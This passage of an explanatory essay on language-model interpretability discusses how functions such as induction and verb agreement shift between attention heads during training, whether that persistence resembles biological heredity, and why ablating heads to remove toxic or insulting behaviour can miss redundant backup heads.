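If the early set is {A, B, C, D, E} and the final set is {A, B, F}, three heads have left, one has joined, and the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. If {A} grows to {A, B, C}, the overlap is 1/3, also 0.33, although no head has left.

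The overlap was 0.33 in Pythia, 0.33 in OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo, heads joined but none left, so the low overlap reflects growth rather than turnover. In Pythia and OLMoE, some heads left and others joined. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE were 7.15, which fell from 165 times the baseline to 3, and 6.1, which fell from 156 to 1. Over the same period, head 9.8 rose from 25 times the baseline to 165.

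A head can lose the induction pattern and still contribute to induction. Xu tested this by zeroing groups of heads early in training and again at the end:

- Three departing heads in Pythia turned into attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text is. Zeroing them cost 10.2 percentage points of accuracy early on and had no detectable effect at the end.
- Head 6.1 in OLMoE came to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is information that induction requires. Zeroing it at the end still cost 3.1 points.

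The overlap of 0.29 therefore exaggerates how much of OLMoE's induction circuit changed. Some kinds of head also don't lose their function. In all three models, every head that became an attention sink remained one.

Xu concludes that the ability to do induction is stable while the heads performing it are not. But accuracy on the random sequences was only about 4–5% at the end of training. Early on, zeroing three heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, so it must have scored at least 10.2% then. The ability therefore persisted but weakened on this test. Ordinary text might give a different result, and Xu had only one training run of each model.

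An attention head may shift from one function to a more specialised one during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, and that their induction scores then fall as their function-vector scores rise. The study found no change in the opposite direction.

The overlap can be lower still for heads that help recall facts. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) sorted the heads of OLMo-7B by whether they contribute to a single fact, a type of fact or text in general. For single-fact heads, the overlap between the final model and the previous snapshot was only 0.2. They describe that snapshot as just before the final model, but it was taken at 838 billion tokens and training ended at 2,731 billion. A head also leaves the single-fact category if it starts contributing more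 broadly, even while it still helps recall the same fact. The number of single-fact heads grew from 11 to 99 over training, so the overlap between the earliest and final sets could be at most about 0.11, even if all 11 original heads stayed in the category.

### Subject-verb agreement

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of a handover. They studied how Pythia models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia-1B learned this within the first 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, reaching 99.0% accuracy, and finished training at 94.8%.

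Yao and colleagues tested each head in two ways and used the lower of the two resulting percentages as its score. First, they mean-ablated the head and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb disappeared. Second, they replaced the head's output with its output on the sentence with the opposite subject and measured how far the preference moved towards the wrong verb.

| Training step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
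|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Head 15.7 lost most of its role long after the model had learned agreement, and head 13.7 took over.

The MLP neurons that process the subject changed less. At step 18,000, 21 neurons were enough to account for half of the effect on the verb, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end. Neurons that had mainly influenced the verb through head 15.7 gradually came to do so through head 13.7.

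The researchers also compared ten training runs of Pythia-410M, each started from different random weights. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the leading head changed in six runs and the three strongest heads changed in all ten. Two of the six runs had sudden rises in loss, so they may not represent normal training.

### Do the old and new heads overlap in time?

In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 13.7 both had substantial effects at steps 8,000 and 18,000. From step 5,000 on, the scores of the three heads in the table add up to between 77% and 87% at every checkpoint shown. These scores may not add up exactly to the heads' joint effect, but the steady total is consistent with a gradual transfer of the function between heads.

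The evidence from the other studies is less direct. Tigges and colleagues showed that one successor head faded as another strengthened, but they compared what the heads do, not how much the model relies on them. Xu tracked attention patterns at up to ten checkpoints, but zeroed heads only near the beginning and at the end.

### Was the new head a backup?

To find out, researchers would have to ablate the old head before the handover and see whether the future successor does more. None of the three studies did this. Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that self-repair keeps performance stable, but leave the question open.

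Layer order partly settles whether the heads that took over in Pythia-1B had been backup heads. Head 13.7 is in an earlier layer than head 15.7, so it can't have been a backup head for 15.7 in the sense used for GPT-2 small. Head 11.0 is in a later layer than head 5.9, so it could have been a backup for 5.9. In OLMoE, head 9.8 could likewise have been a backup for heads 6.1 and 7.15, which are both in earlier layers.

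Xu zeroed the heads that later joined OLMoE's induction circuit, which lowered performance by 1.7 points early in training and 4.3 at the end. But the old heads were still working at the early checkpoint, so the early effect would also be small if the later heads were already backups. Gong and colleagues show that this kind of test can be misleading. When they ranked heads in GPT-2 small by ablating each one alone, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. This rose to 94% when they ranked heads by how much each one's importance increased without the name movers.

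Some evidence suggests that training can build up backups. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on the Mary-and-John task increased the self-repair of name mover 9.9. The paper suggests that the number of backup name movers had grown, but does not confirm this. Rushing and Nanda found that the fully trained Pythia-1B can compensate for lost heads, but this doesn't show whether backups later become successors.

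A successor could also be a similar head that never served as a backup. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well one head's keys (the vectors compared with queries to assign attention) can be predicted from another's. Before training, one head's keys accounted for less than 5% of the variation in another's. The similarity grew during training, increasingly between heads in the same layer. Those heads can't compensate for each other's removal within a forward pass, but further training could still shift a function from one to another.

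### Is the shared loss enough?

The training loss can preserve a function without any backup. Suppose an old head contributes a and a new head contributes b to a logit difference y = a + b, and the best value of y is 3. With the same kind of squared loss as for the copied units, ½(y − 3)², both contributions have the gradient y − 3, and any split that adds up to 3 is equally good. Suppose a starts at 3 and b at 0, and training on other text lowers a by 0.2. Training on the loss then raises both contributions equally until y is 3 again, with a at 2.9 and b at 0.1. After ten such disturbances, a is 2 and b is 1. After thirty, a is 0 and b is 3, yet y has never fallen below 2.8.

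The loss on this task therefore explains why the total recovers, but not why the work keeps moving from the old head to the new one. Something else, such as weight decay or a more useful function elsewhere, must keep reducing the old head's role in the task. The new head must also have access to the right information and be able to learn to use it. In Pythia-1B, neurons that already carried the subject's number could supply that information to head 13.7.

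Comparisons between training runs also suggest that the loss does not determine which head performs a given function. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared models of the same design trained from different random starting weights and found that the residual stream was much more similar across runs than the attention heads were. Weight decay made the heads more consistent between runs, so the training method also affects which heads develop.

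One of the unusual Pythia-410M runs shows that the neurons don't have to persist either. None of its 12 important neurons at step 50,000 was in the corresponding set at the end. Loss rose suddenly in between, but verb agreement did not suffer. In the other unusual run, the model lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and then relearned it. Comparing only the early and final models would have missed that interruption.

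None of the studies tested what causes a handover, and Yao and colleagues say they have no explanation. One test would be to resume training from step 2,000 with head 13.7 permanently ablated. If another head replaced 15.7 at about the same time, the handover would not depend on 13.7 specifically. If 15.7 kept performing the function, the growth of 13.7 would be a more likely cause than the decline of 15.7.

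### Replacement in evolution

Evolution can also preserve a trait while changing what produces it. Biologists call this developmental system drift when related species develop the same structure by different means. For example, the worms *C. elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* both form the vulva, the opening through which they lay eggs, from corresponding cells. The process is started by a signal related to epidermal growth factor in *C. elegans*, but by signals from a different family, called Wnt, in *P. pacificus*. Their common ancestor very probably had a vulva too, so the structure persisted while the signal changed in at least one lineage.

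This resembles the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, where the neurons at the subject largely persisted while a different head came to carry their signal. But biologists have to infer the intermediate stages in the worms.

An unrelated gene can also take over a role, which geneticists call non-orthologous gene displacement. Phosphoglycerate mutase, an enzyme that cells need to break down sugar, exists in two forms with unrelated sequences. Humans have one form, plants have the other, and *E. coli* has both. Since one cell can carry both forms, an ancestor could have gained the second before losing the first and kept the reaction going throughout.

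Heads 15.7 and 13.7 match this case closely because neither is a copy of the other and they overlapped in time. The new part also didn't have to receive anything from the old one, which bears on whether such continuity is inheritance. The comparison is weaker for how the new part arises. A cell can acquire a working gene from another species all at once, while head 13.7 improved gradually as training adjusted both heads to reduce the same error. A cell that needs the reaction must also keep at least one working enzyme throughout, whereas a model can lose an ability during training and relearn it later.

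## Whether persistence of function counts as replication or heredity

In Pythia-1B, head 13.7 took over from head 15.7, and the model kept choosing mostly the right verbs. In GPT-2 small, backup heads copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing. It is tempting to describe both cases as heredity, as if a function had passed from one head to another the way a gene passes from parent to offspring. An argument for doing so would have four steps:

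1. A function can survive the loss of the part that performed it.
2. If another part goes on performing it, the function has continued.
3. Replication provides this kind of continuity. A gene outlasts any one molecule of DNA because cells keep making copies of it.
4. A function that outlasts its performers is therefore a replicator, or something close to one.

Ablations and training records support the first step. The second step is reasonable, though it depends on how finely we describe the function. The conclusion doesn't follow, because something can persist without being replicated.

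### How finely to describe a function

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) points out that two objects are never identical if we describe them finely enough, while a coarse description can make a parent and its offspring look like exact copies. Without a principled reason to prefer one description, any claim that something replicates is arbitrary.

Whether a function has persisted also depends on how finely we describe it. After losing its name mover heads, GPT-2 small still gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, so on a coarse description the function has persisted. The difference between the two logits is 5% smaller, so on a finer description the function has changed slightly. We can settle the question by deciding in advance which output to measure and how large a change to tolerate.

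The function that persists is also a kind of activity rather than a particular thing. When a researcher ablates head 9.9, that head stops copying the name. Some other head still copies it, but we can't infer from this how that other head gained the ability.

### Enzymes and prions

A cell replaces its enzymes as they break down, so a reaction can continue much longer than any one enzyme molecule lasts. The cell builds the old and new molecules from the same gene, and the old ones don't make the new ones.

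In *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, Papale (2020) follows the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau in calling this multiplication. Multiplication only requires that something produces new entities of the relevant kind, and the producer can be of a different kind, like the machinery that builds proteins. Papale reserves "reproduction" for cases where particular earlier individuals, the parents, have a privileged influence on the structure, function or material of the new ones.

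Prions come closer to reproducing. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins fold into its own shape, and they can do the same to others. We can distinguish reproduction from replacement by checking whether accidental features are passed on. A prion with an unusual shape can pass that shape on, but the enzyme that replaces a damaged one does not share the damage.

We can test heads in the same way. In the earlier example of a handover, an old head contributes a and a new head contributes b to a logit difference y = a + b, whose best value is 3. Suppose the old head is flawed and we hold its contribution at 3.5. The gradient for the new head is y − 3, which is 0.5 when b is 0, so training lowers b to −0.5, which corrects the flaw. If we then remove the old head, training raises b to 3, the best value for the training text, rather than to 3.5. The new head therefore does not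 inherit the flaw, although the old head affected what it learned.

### What counts as a parent or a replicator

Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, published in 1970, don't require exact copying. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, lists them:

- Individuals in a population vary in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Individuals with different characteristics survive and reproduce at different rates.
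- Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations.

For a single trait, heritability is roughly the slope of the line that predicts the offspring's average from the parent's value. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a parent of size 0.75 has three offspring with an average size of 0.85, and a parent of size 1 has four with an average of 0.90. Then

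heritability = (0.90 − 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 0.2

The offspring's average size is (3 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.90) ÷ 7, or about 0.879. If both parents had left the same number of offspring, it would have stayed at 0.875. Selection therefore increased the average slightly, even though the offspring resemble their parents only weakly. So heredity is a weaker requirement than replication, but we still have to know which individuals are the parents.

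Richard Dawkins defined a replicator in 1982 as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". He also expected replicators to last, multiply and stay accurate, and they last as copies that descend from one another. Sterelny, Smith and Dickison later made the role of descent more explicit. For them, a copy must come from a process whose function is to preserve what the original does, and must be able to give rise to further copies, so similarity alone is not enough.

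David Hull distinguished replicators from interactors, the entities that interact with their environment as wholes. An organism is usually an interactor, and its genes are replicators. In Hull's account, selection occurs when the spread of some interactors and the extinction of others cause some of the replicators that produced them to last longer than others.

James Griesemer's concept of a reproducer requires material overlap, meaning that part of the parent becomes part of the offspring. A reproducer also develops, and its offspring must be able to develop and reproduce. Griesemer and William Wimsatt treat copying without shared material as a separate kind of multiplication.

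Peter Godfrey-Smith sets a less demanding standard, defining inheritance as similarity between parent and offspring that is due to the parents' causal role. In what he calls formal reproduction, parents pass on form or structure without contributing material, as prions and retroviruses do. Scaffolded reproducers, another of his categories, include viruses and chromosomes, which reproduce only as part of a larger unit or with the help of another entity's machinery. He thinks the capacity to reproduce comes in degrees, so many marginal cases count to some extent.

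### Four cases

| Case | Did something make the new part from an old one? | Shared material? | Does the old part cause the resemblance? | Lewontin's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated gene | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can meet all three in a population of organisms |
| Backup head after ablation | No | No | No | No parents or offspring |
| Head that takes over in training | No | No | Nobody has shown that it does | No parents or offspring |
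| Copied layer | Yes | No | Yes | Variation and heredity, but equal numbers of copies |

A duplicated gene is a clear case of replication, although unequal exchange between chromosomes doesn't itself copy the gene. It brings together two versions made by earlier DNA replication, so they are more like siblings than parent and offspring. Each new DNA molecule keeps one strand of the old one, which provides the material overlap that Griesemer requires for reproduction. But he also requires development, and genes don't develop by themselves, so the reproducer in his account is the cell or organism that contains them. Godfrey-Smith would call the gene a scaffolded reproducer, because it depends on the cell's machinery to be copied.

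A backup head meets none of the definitions. Head 10.10 exists before the ablation and has the same weights afterwards, so the ablation produces no new head. A parent in Godfrey-Smith's sense should also make its offspring more like itself, but McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output makes later backup heads attend to "Mary" less. The backups therefore behave more like the name movers when the name movers are ablated.

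Head 13.7 in Pythia-1B is harder to classify because it acquired a role it didn't have before. The training program never copied weights into it from head 15.7. If everything that influenced its training counted as a parent, its parents would include most of the network and a vast number of texts. Godfrey-Smith warns that "if there are too many parents there are no parents at all".

Head 15.7 may have influenced head 13.7 indirectly, by leading certain neurons to carry the subject's number in a usable form. Head 13.7 later used many of the same neurons. Sterelny, Smith and Dickison argue that even an animal's burrow can be a replicator if later generations keep using it and its features affect them. The neurons might play a similar part. But training on verb agreement could have produced those neurons without 15.7. Researchers could test this by disabling 15.7 from the start of training and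 checking whether 13.7 still takes on the same role in the same way.

A copied layer comes closest to a duplicated gene. When Kapl and colleagues repeatedly duplicated the middle layers of a growing model, their program made copies of copies. It read numbers in one place and wrote the same numbers in another, so no material passed between the layers. Taken literally, Griesemer's requirement rules this out as reproduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Griesemer thinks that Godfrey-Smith reads too much into the requirement, and that the main point is that parents cause their progeny. A copied layer meets that looser condition and is also a good example of formal, scaffolded reproduction.

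Kapl and colleagues' model still doesn't fully meet Lewontin's conditions. Its heads varied, and many copies kept the behaviour of their originals, but each original head ended up with nine versions whether it was useful or not, so this was replication without natural selection.

### Persistence without reproduction

Some philosophers of biology think requiring parents and offspring leaves out real cases of natural selection. Frédéric Bouchard argues that selection can act on things that simply last longer than others. His example is the quaking aspen, which can spread by sending up new trunks from a shared root system. A grove that looks like a forest may be one plant, and it can survive for thousands of years this way. Papale replies that the trunks do reproduce, because new trunks grow from old ones and can differ from them.

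*From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat 2013) uses an example from Van Valen that avoids this objection. When granite weathers, its feldspar and mica become clay, but its quartz grains last. Most beaches therefore consist of quartz grains, although no grain ever reproduced. Bourrat uses the term "survivors" for things that undergo only this type of selection.

Suppose there are 100 grains each of two minerals, and each period 90% of the harder grains survive but only 50% of the softer ones. After three periods, about 73 harder grains and 12 or 13 softer ones are left. The harder grains' share has risen from 50% to about 85%, while the total has fallen from 200 to about 85.

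Populations of survivors normally die out before they can accumulate many improvements. In one of Bourrat's simulations, a population of 5,000 survivors quickly died out. Adding an individual that could reproduce but not pass on that ability only delayed extinction. The population could maintain its size once offspring inherited the ability to reproduce. Bourrat concludes that selection among things that at first only persisted can produce reproduction and heredity.

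If Bourrat is right, a function could take part in natural selection without being a replicator. This doesn't support the claim that persistent functions are replicators, because things can persist without replicating, as his example of a quartz grain shows.

It is also doubtful that heads behave like survivors during training. In the models that Xu studied, all the heads that became attention sinks remained sinks, while some induction heads lost their pattern. Training changed what some heads did, but no head disappeared, so the sinks outlasted the induction heads only in a loose sense.

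Lewontin distinguished variational evolution, in which the mix of individuals changes, from transformational evolution, in which the individuals themselves change. Suppose two of a model's ten heads copy names, and later five do. If the program had replaced three of the other heads with copies of those two, the change would be variational. In ordinary training, three of the other heads learn to copy names, so the change is transformational.

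### Memory without parents

Papale proposes a broader account in which a population can have heredity even if no individual is the parent of another. He calls this heredity "memory" and defines it as the correlation between a population's successive states. Natural selection in its minimal form requires only memory and variation that affects fitness. Producing new adaptations typically also requires regeneration, the population's capacity to maintain or increase its size through any kind of multiplication.

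Charbonneau illustrates memory with an imaginary machine that synthesises bacteria and exposes them to environmental pressures. The machine records how well each type does and uses the record to synthesise the next generation. Successful types become more common and improvements can accumulate, although no bacterium influences its successors as a parent would.

Papale also cites Joan Roughgarden's model of animals or plants together with their microbes. Hosts with more beneficial microbes contribute more to the next generation. The hosts and microbes then go into separate pools, from which the model assembles new combinations at random. Beneficial microbes still become more common, because combinations that did well contributed more to the pools.

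This is the best case for treating training as a form of heredity, since the training program is also outside the heads and shapes all of them. Training also has plenty of memory in Papale's sense, because each step starts from the weights the previous step left. But Papale says memory can exist without selection, so we also have to ask how success affects what comes next.

Charbonneau's machine makes more bacteria of a given type because that type succeeded. In gradient descent, by contrast, one head's success makes it less likely that another will learn to do the same thing. In the two-head example, a successful old head brings y close to 3 and so leaves the new head little to learn.

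Heads can also work together, for example when a later head depends on an earlier one's output. But this tends to make the later head learn a complementary task rather than resemble the earlier one.

### The song and the singers

An account from research on microbial communities seems to fit changing heads best. An animal often acquires its microbes from its surroundings rather than from its parents, and the species can differ between animals or change over one animal's life, but the community's biochemical functions vary less. Doolittle and Booth (2016), in *It's the song, not the singer*, therefore propose that selection acts on the pattern of interactions (the song) rather than on the species that carry it out (the singers).

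Their proposal also explains how a pattern can recruit performers. Suppose one microbe's waste is another's food, and the second microbe produces something that a third can use. This chain lets species live by performing one of its steps, so species with suitable genes evolve and become common. When conditions are right, these species come together and recreate the chain. Versions of the chain that are easier to recreate will spread more.

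Doolittle and Inkpen develop this idea in *Processes and patterns of interaction as units of selection* (2018). According to Papale, they write "re-production" with a hyphen to mean that something produces the pattern again, without the pattern having offspring. Doolittle later suggested that identity over time could replace heritability for entities that persist instead of reproducing.

Verb agreement in Pythia-1B resembles a song in that the ability persisted while the heads mainly responsible for it changed. For the rest of the account to apply, the existing ability would also have to lead new heads to perform it. Microbial species evolve to perform a step partly because the chain already exists. In training, however, the text contains verbs that agree with their subjects whether or not any head has learned agreement, so a new head that learned it would lower the loss even if no head had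 done so before.

Heads that perform a function could still help recruit other heads in the same network to perform it. Other components may come to rely on the function's result, so that removing it would increase the loss in more than one way. We could test for this by comparing two networks that lack the function, where only the first has other components that have learned to use it. If a head learned the function sooner in the first network, the function's earlier performance would have helped to recruit a successor.

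Even then, selection among functions would require competition, because persistence-based selection explains why one thing lasted longer than others. Doolittle makes this point about the common ancestor of all known life, which must have had competitors whose descendants died out. In a network, two methods of making verbs agree might compete, with one spreading to more heads because it was easier to learn. A function's persistence alone doesn't show that it won such a competition.

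Papale objects more generally that treating processes as the units of selection doesn't answer critics of selection on whole communities. These critics say that the evolution of the member species explains everything that needs explaining, and they can also say that smaller processes explain a larger one. In a network, we already know the smaller process, since gradient descent updates every weight. An account of selection among functions would have to predict something that we couldn't predict as easily from those updates.

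An even broader category, the reconstitutor, would include the functions of a network. Veigl, Suárez and Stencel use the term for any structure that is produced again in every generation, whatever the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we can't easily predict how such a structure will evolve without knowing what passes between generations. The term also doesn't specify whether anything passes between them.

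### Two separate networks and a relearned function

Suppose we train network A to complete sentences of the Mary-and-John type and then delete it. We then train network B on the same text from new random weights, and it learns the task too. The function has persisted after A's deletion because B now performs it. But B would have learned the same thing if A had never existed, so A can't be its parent.

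Merullo and colleagues found the same circuit in GPT-2 medium as in GPT-2 small. The two models were trained separately, but their shared text and loss are a common cause that can produce similar heads in both without anything passing between them. A common cause can also give a second head the same function as the first within a single model.

A common cause can produce what looks like heritability. Suppose we repeat the experiment with ten pairs of networks and give each pair a different collection of text. When A is good at the task, B will tend to be good at it too, because some collections contain more suitable sentences. If we plotted B's performance against A's, the slope would be positive, as it is when we plot offspring against parents for a heritable trait. To find out whether B inherits anything from A, we would have to change A while keeping B's text the same.

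Lean, Doolittle and Bielawski (2022), in *Community-level evolutionary processes*, warn of a similar confusion in ecology, where researchers often conflate inheritance with heritability. Heritability is a statistical measure of resemblance, whereas inheritance requires a process that transmits the trait. The experiments they discuss show that communities can have both, but because the researchers built the inheritance into the design, the results are only weak evidence that selection acts on communities in nature.

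Both networks learn regularities of human language from the training text, so one could argue that they inherit the function from the people who wrote that text. But the text contains sentences rather than attention heads, so the way heads divide the work doesn't come from the writers. Even if the function did come from the writers, A and B would share a source, and neither would have inherited the function from the other. The same would be true of an old and a new head in one network.

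The result would be different if we trained B on A's answers instead of the original text, which engineers call distillation. If A made an unusual mistake, B could learn to make it too, and changing A would change B. A would then cause the resemblance, as Godfrey-Smith's definition requires, even though nobody had copied any weights. So functions can be inherited, but only if there is a way for one performer's particular features to pass to another.

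Suppose we erase a function by replacing all of a network's weights with new random numbers, then train the network on the same text again, and the function returns. The components that used to perform it can't have passed it on, because the network contained no trace of it after the erasure. The text and the program that rewards good predictions survived.

Genes don't come back in this way. If a species loses every copy of a gene and can't acquire one from another species, selection for its function won't restore the original sequence. A different gene may evolve to do the same job, but that would be another example of convergence.

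Most real losses are less complete. In one run of Pythia-410M, the model largely lost its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects and then relearned it, but other parts of the network may have kept useful information. If a network relearns a function as slowly as it first learned it, and in a different way, there is no sign that anything useful remained. If it relearns the function much faster, it probably kept something, although that wouldn't mean that one head had passed the function to another.

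### How heads could evolve by natural selection

Engineers could design a training program in which heads meet all of Lewontin's conditions. For example, every thousand steps, the program could measure how much each head lowers the loss, overwrite the ten least useful heads with copies of the ten most useful, and make small random changes to each copy's weights. All the heads would continue to train between rounds.

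The heads would vary because of their different starting weights, their training and the random changes. Useful heads would leave more copies, which gives differential success. To measure heredity, researchers could score each original on a task such as copying names, score its copies after further training, and calculate the slope of the copies' scores against the originals'. They would also need a comparison group in which the program overwrites heads at the same positions with unrelated weights. If those heads came to resemble the originals as closely as the copies did, the shared text and loss would explain the resemblance. If only the copies kept the originals' quirks, the copies would have inherited them.

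The layers that Kapl and colleagues copied could be studied in the same way. To allow selection, their method would only have to copy the more useful layers more often, instead of giving every original layer the same number of copies.

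## Removing unwanted behaviour from a model whose weights stay fixed

If a language model sometimes insults its users, an engineer could try to stop this without retraining it by finding the attention heads that produce the insults and ablating them whenever the model runs. The weights don't change, so the model can't relearn the behaviour, but it can still insult users if the search missed other heads that can produce insults.

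### When either of two heads is enough

Let heads A and B both be able to produce the behaviour, which has a score of 3 in the intact model. What happens when the engineer ablates them depends on how they combine. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three cases and name them after logic gates:

| | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
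|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough (OR) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The heads' effects add (ADDER) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| The behaviour needs both heads (AND) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search that ablates one head at a time and ranks the heads by how much the behaviour weakens finds both members of the ADDER pair. In the OR pair, A and B each score zero, the same as a head unrelated to insults. If three heads are each sufficient, ablating any two of them together also scores zero.

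Because the residual stream is a sum, an OR pair requires some component that responds nonlinearly or compensates when one head is removed. For example, B might be a later head that writes only what A has left out, or a component after both heads might respond as strongly to one signal as to two.

A circuit that explains a behaviour can be a poor guide to removing it. According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour includes only one connection from each OR gate, because one is enough, but the smallest set whose removal stops the behaviour has to include all of them. An AND gate needs all its connections, so the first circuit includes them all, while the second set needs only one. An engineer who disables a minimal explanatory circuit may therefore leave an alternative route intact at every OR gate.

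### The cost of trying combinations

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. At one second per test, testing all the pairs would take just under three hours, the triples between five and six days, and the sets of four more than six months. The three name movers and eight known backup heads make a set of 11. There are about nine quadrillion sets of that size, and testing them all would take roughly 300 million years. A larger model with 1,600 heads has almost 1.3 million pairs.

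Researchers therefore use shortcuts, each of which can miss part of an OR pair. A greedy search ablates each component in turn and leaves it off if the behaviour survives. If the search ablates A first, the behaviour continues, so A stays off. Ablating B then stops the behaviour, so the search keeps B as part of the circuit. If the engineer now ablates only B in the full model, A still produces the insults. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

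Gradient-based searches are faster because they estimate the importance of every component at once, from how a tiny change in its output would affect the score. But while A is fully active, a tiny change in B doesn't affect the score, and vice versa, so both estimates are zero. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. Like greedy searches, they tend to keep only one connection from an OR gate, and the starting values influence which one.

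Restoring components instead of ablating them can reveal OR pairs without testing combinations. Chen and colleagues run the model on an altered prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour, then restore one component's output from the original prompt. Restoring either head in an OR pair brings the behaviour back, so the test identifies both. It misses AND pairs, which ordinary ablation finds, so Chen and colleagues use both methods.

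On three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing circuits found with both tests did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by ablation alone. The difference was largest for the gradient-based method. But to sort connections into gates correctly, the two searches must keep similar numbers of connections. Otherwise, some additive connections are misclassified.

### Searching after the first removal

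Once the engineer knows some of the heads responsible, searching for their backups takes much less computation. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once with the known heads working and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. For the three name movers in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 evaluations: two for each of the 141 other heads, plus two shared by all of them.

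Ablating the name movers together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, which a ranking of single heads could not have predicted. Adding the heads found by this method to an incomplete circuit roughly halved the measured incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.

The method needs a known set of heads to start from. Ablating single heads can't provide one for a perfect OR pair, but measuring each head's direct effect on the output sometimes can. If A normally produces the behaviour and B only replaces it when A is ablated, A still adds 3 to the output in the intact model, even though ablating it leaves the output unchanged. Direct effects can miss heads that act mainly through later components. If three heads are each sufficient, ablating A isn't enough to reveal B either, because the third head still produces the behaviour when both are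 ablated.

Cancer researchers use a similar conditional strategy. Some tumours have lost one of two paralogs that buffer each other, so they depend on the remaining one. A drug that blocks the remaining paralog can kill the tumour through synthetic lethality, while healthy cells survive because they still have the other. For example, some glioblastomas (a type of brain tumour) lack ENO1, a gene for an enzyme that helps break down sugar. In laboratory experiments, blocking the product of its paralog, ENO2, kills these cells but largely spares cells that have ENO1. Drug developers are also targeting SMARCA2 in tumours without its paralog SMARCA4.

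In both fields, the loss of one part makes its partner a useful target. But a tumour's missing gene also makes the treatment selective, because healthy cells still have that gene. A model has no equivalent of healthy cells, so ablating heads A and B affects every text it processes, including those on which the heads do useful work.

### Groups of heads that cause a deficit together

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of heads whose removal causes impairments resembling aphasia, a language disorder due to brain damage. The study didn't test removing unwanted behaviour, but it shows how to search for heads whose removal has a specific effect and what else the ablations damage.

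The researchers asked 11 models from four families to retell Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They used a classifier trained on transcripts of people with and without aphasia, along with examples of garbled model output. The search had three targets: aphasia of any type, Broca's aphasia (short, broken phrases) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little content). For each combination of model, task and target, it went as follows:

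1. Zero-ablate each head alone and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier assigns to the target.
2. Ablate the highest-ranked heads together, adding one at a time, until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Put back any heads that the group can do without.

The search reached the target in 54 of 66 combinations, with groups of 1 to 578 heads. The other 12 combinations produced garbled output. Fifty of the 54 groups had at least two heads, and ablating any single head from those 50 groups was not enough to reach the target.

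The researchers point out that this result follows mostly from how the search works, which makes it weak evidence that the heads back each other up. The search adds a second head only if no single head passes 0.5. Suppose each of nine heads raised the probability by 0.06. None would pass alone, but together they would reach 0.54 without any of them compensating for another. The single-head ranking was also uninformative for many heads. In Llama-2-13B-chat, 1,305 of the 1,600 heads could each be removed on its own without changing a word of the Cinderella story.

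On other prompts, the groups chosen for Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 scored answers, but the damage to general abilities was widespread. Across all 54 groups, the median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions fell from 8.5 to 4. The two Llama models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about world history fell from around 70% to between 20% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. An engineer who chose heads to ablate by testing them on a single prompt might likewise damage useful abilities without removing the unwanted behaviour on other prompts.

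### Removing toxic text by cutting connections

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) made an early attempt to remove a behaviour by ablation. They wanted GPT-2 small to produce less toxic text. They divided the model into 158 parts with 11,611 connections between them, and cut individual connections rather than ablating whole heads. This allowed them to stop one component from receiving a head's output while others still received it.

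"Circuit Breaking: Removing Model Behaviors with Targeted Ablation" gave each connection between model components a strength between 0 and 1, then adjusted the strengths by gradient descent while keeping the weights fixed. The training aimed to keep the loss low on ordinary web text and raise it on toxic comments from an internet forum, with a growing penalty for each connection cut. Every strength was then rounded to 0 or 1, which cut 12 connections with zero ablation and 84 with mean ablation. For comparison, the paper also fine-tuned the weights towards the same goals.

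| Model | Toxicity of its text | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

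The toxicity scores come from an automatic classifier and run from 0 to 1. The worst prompts are those where the original model scored above 0.9.

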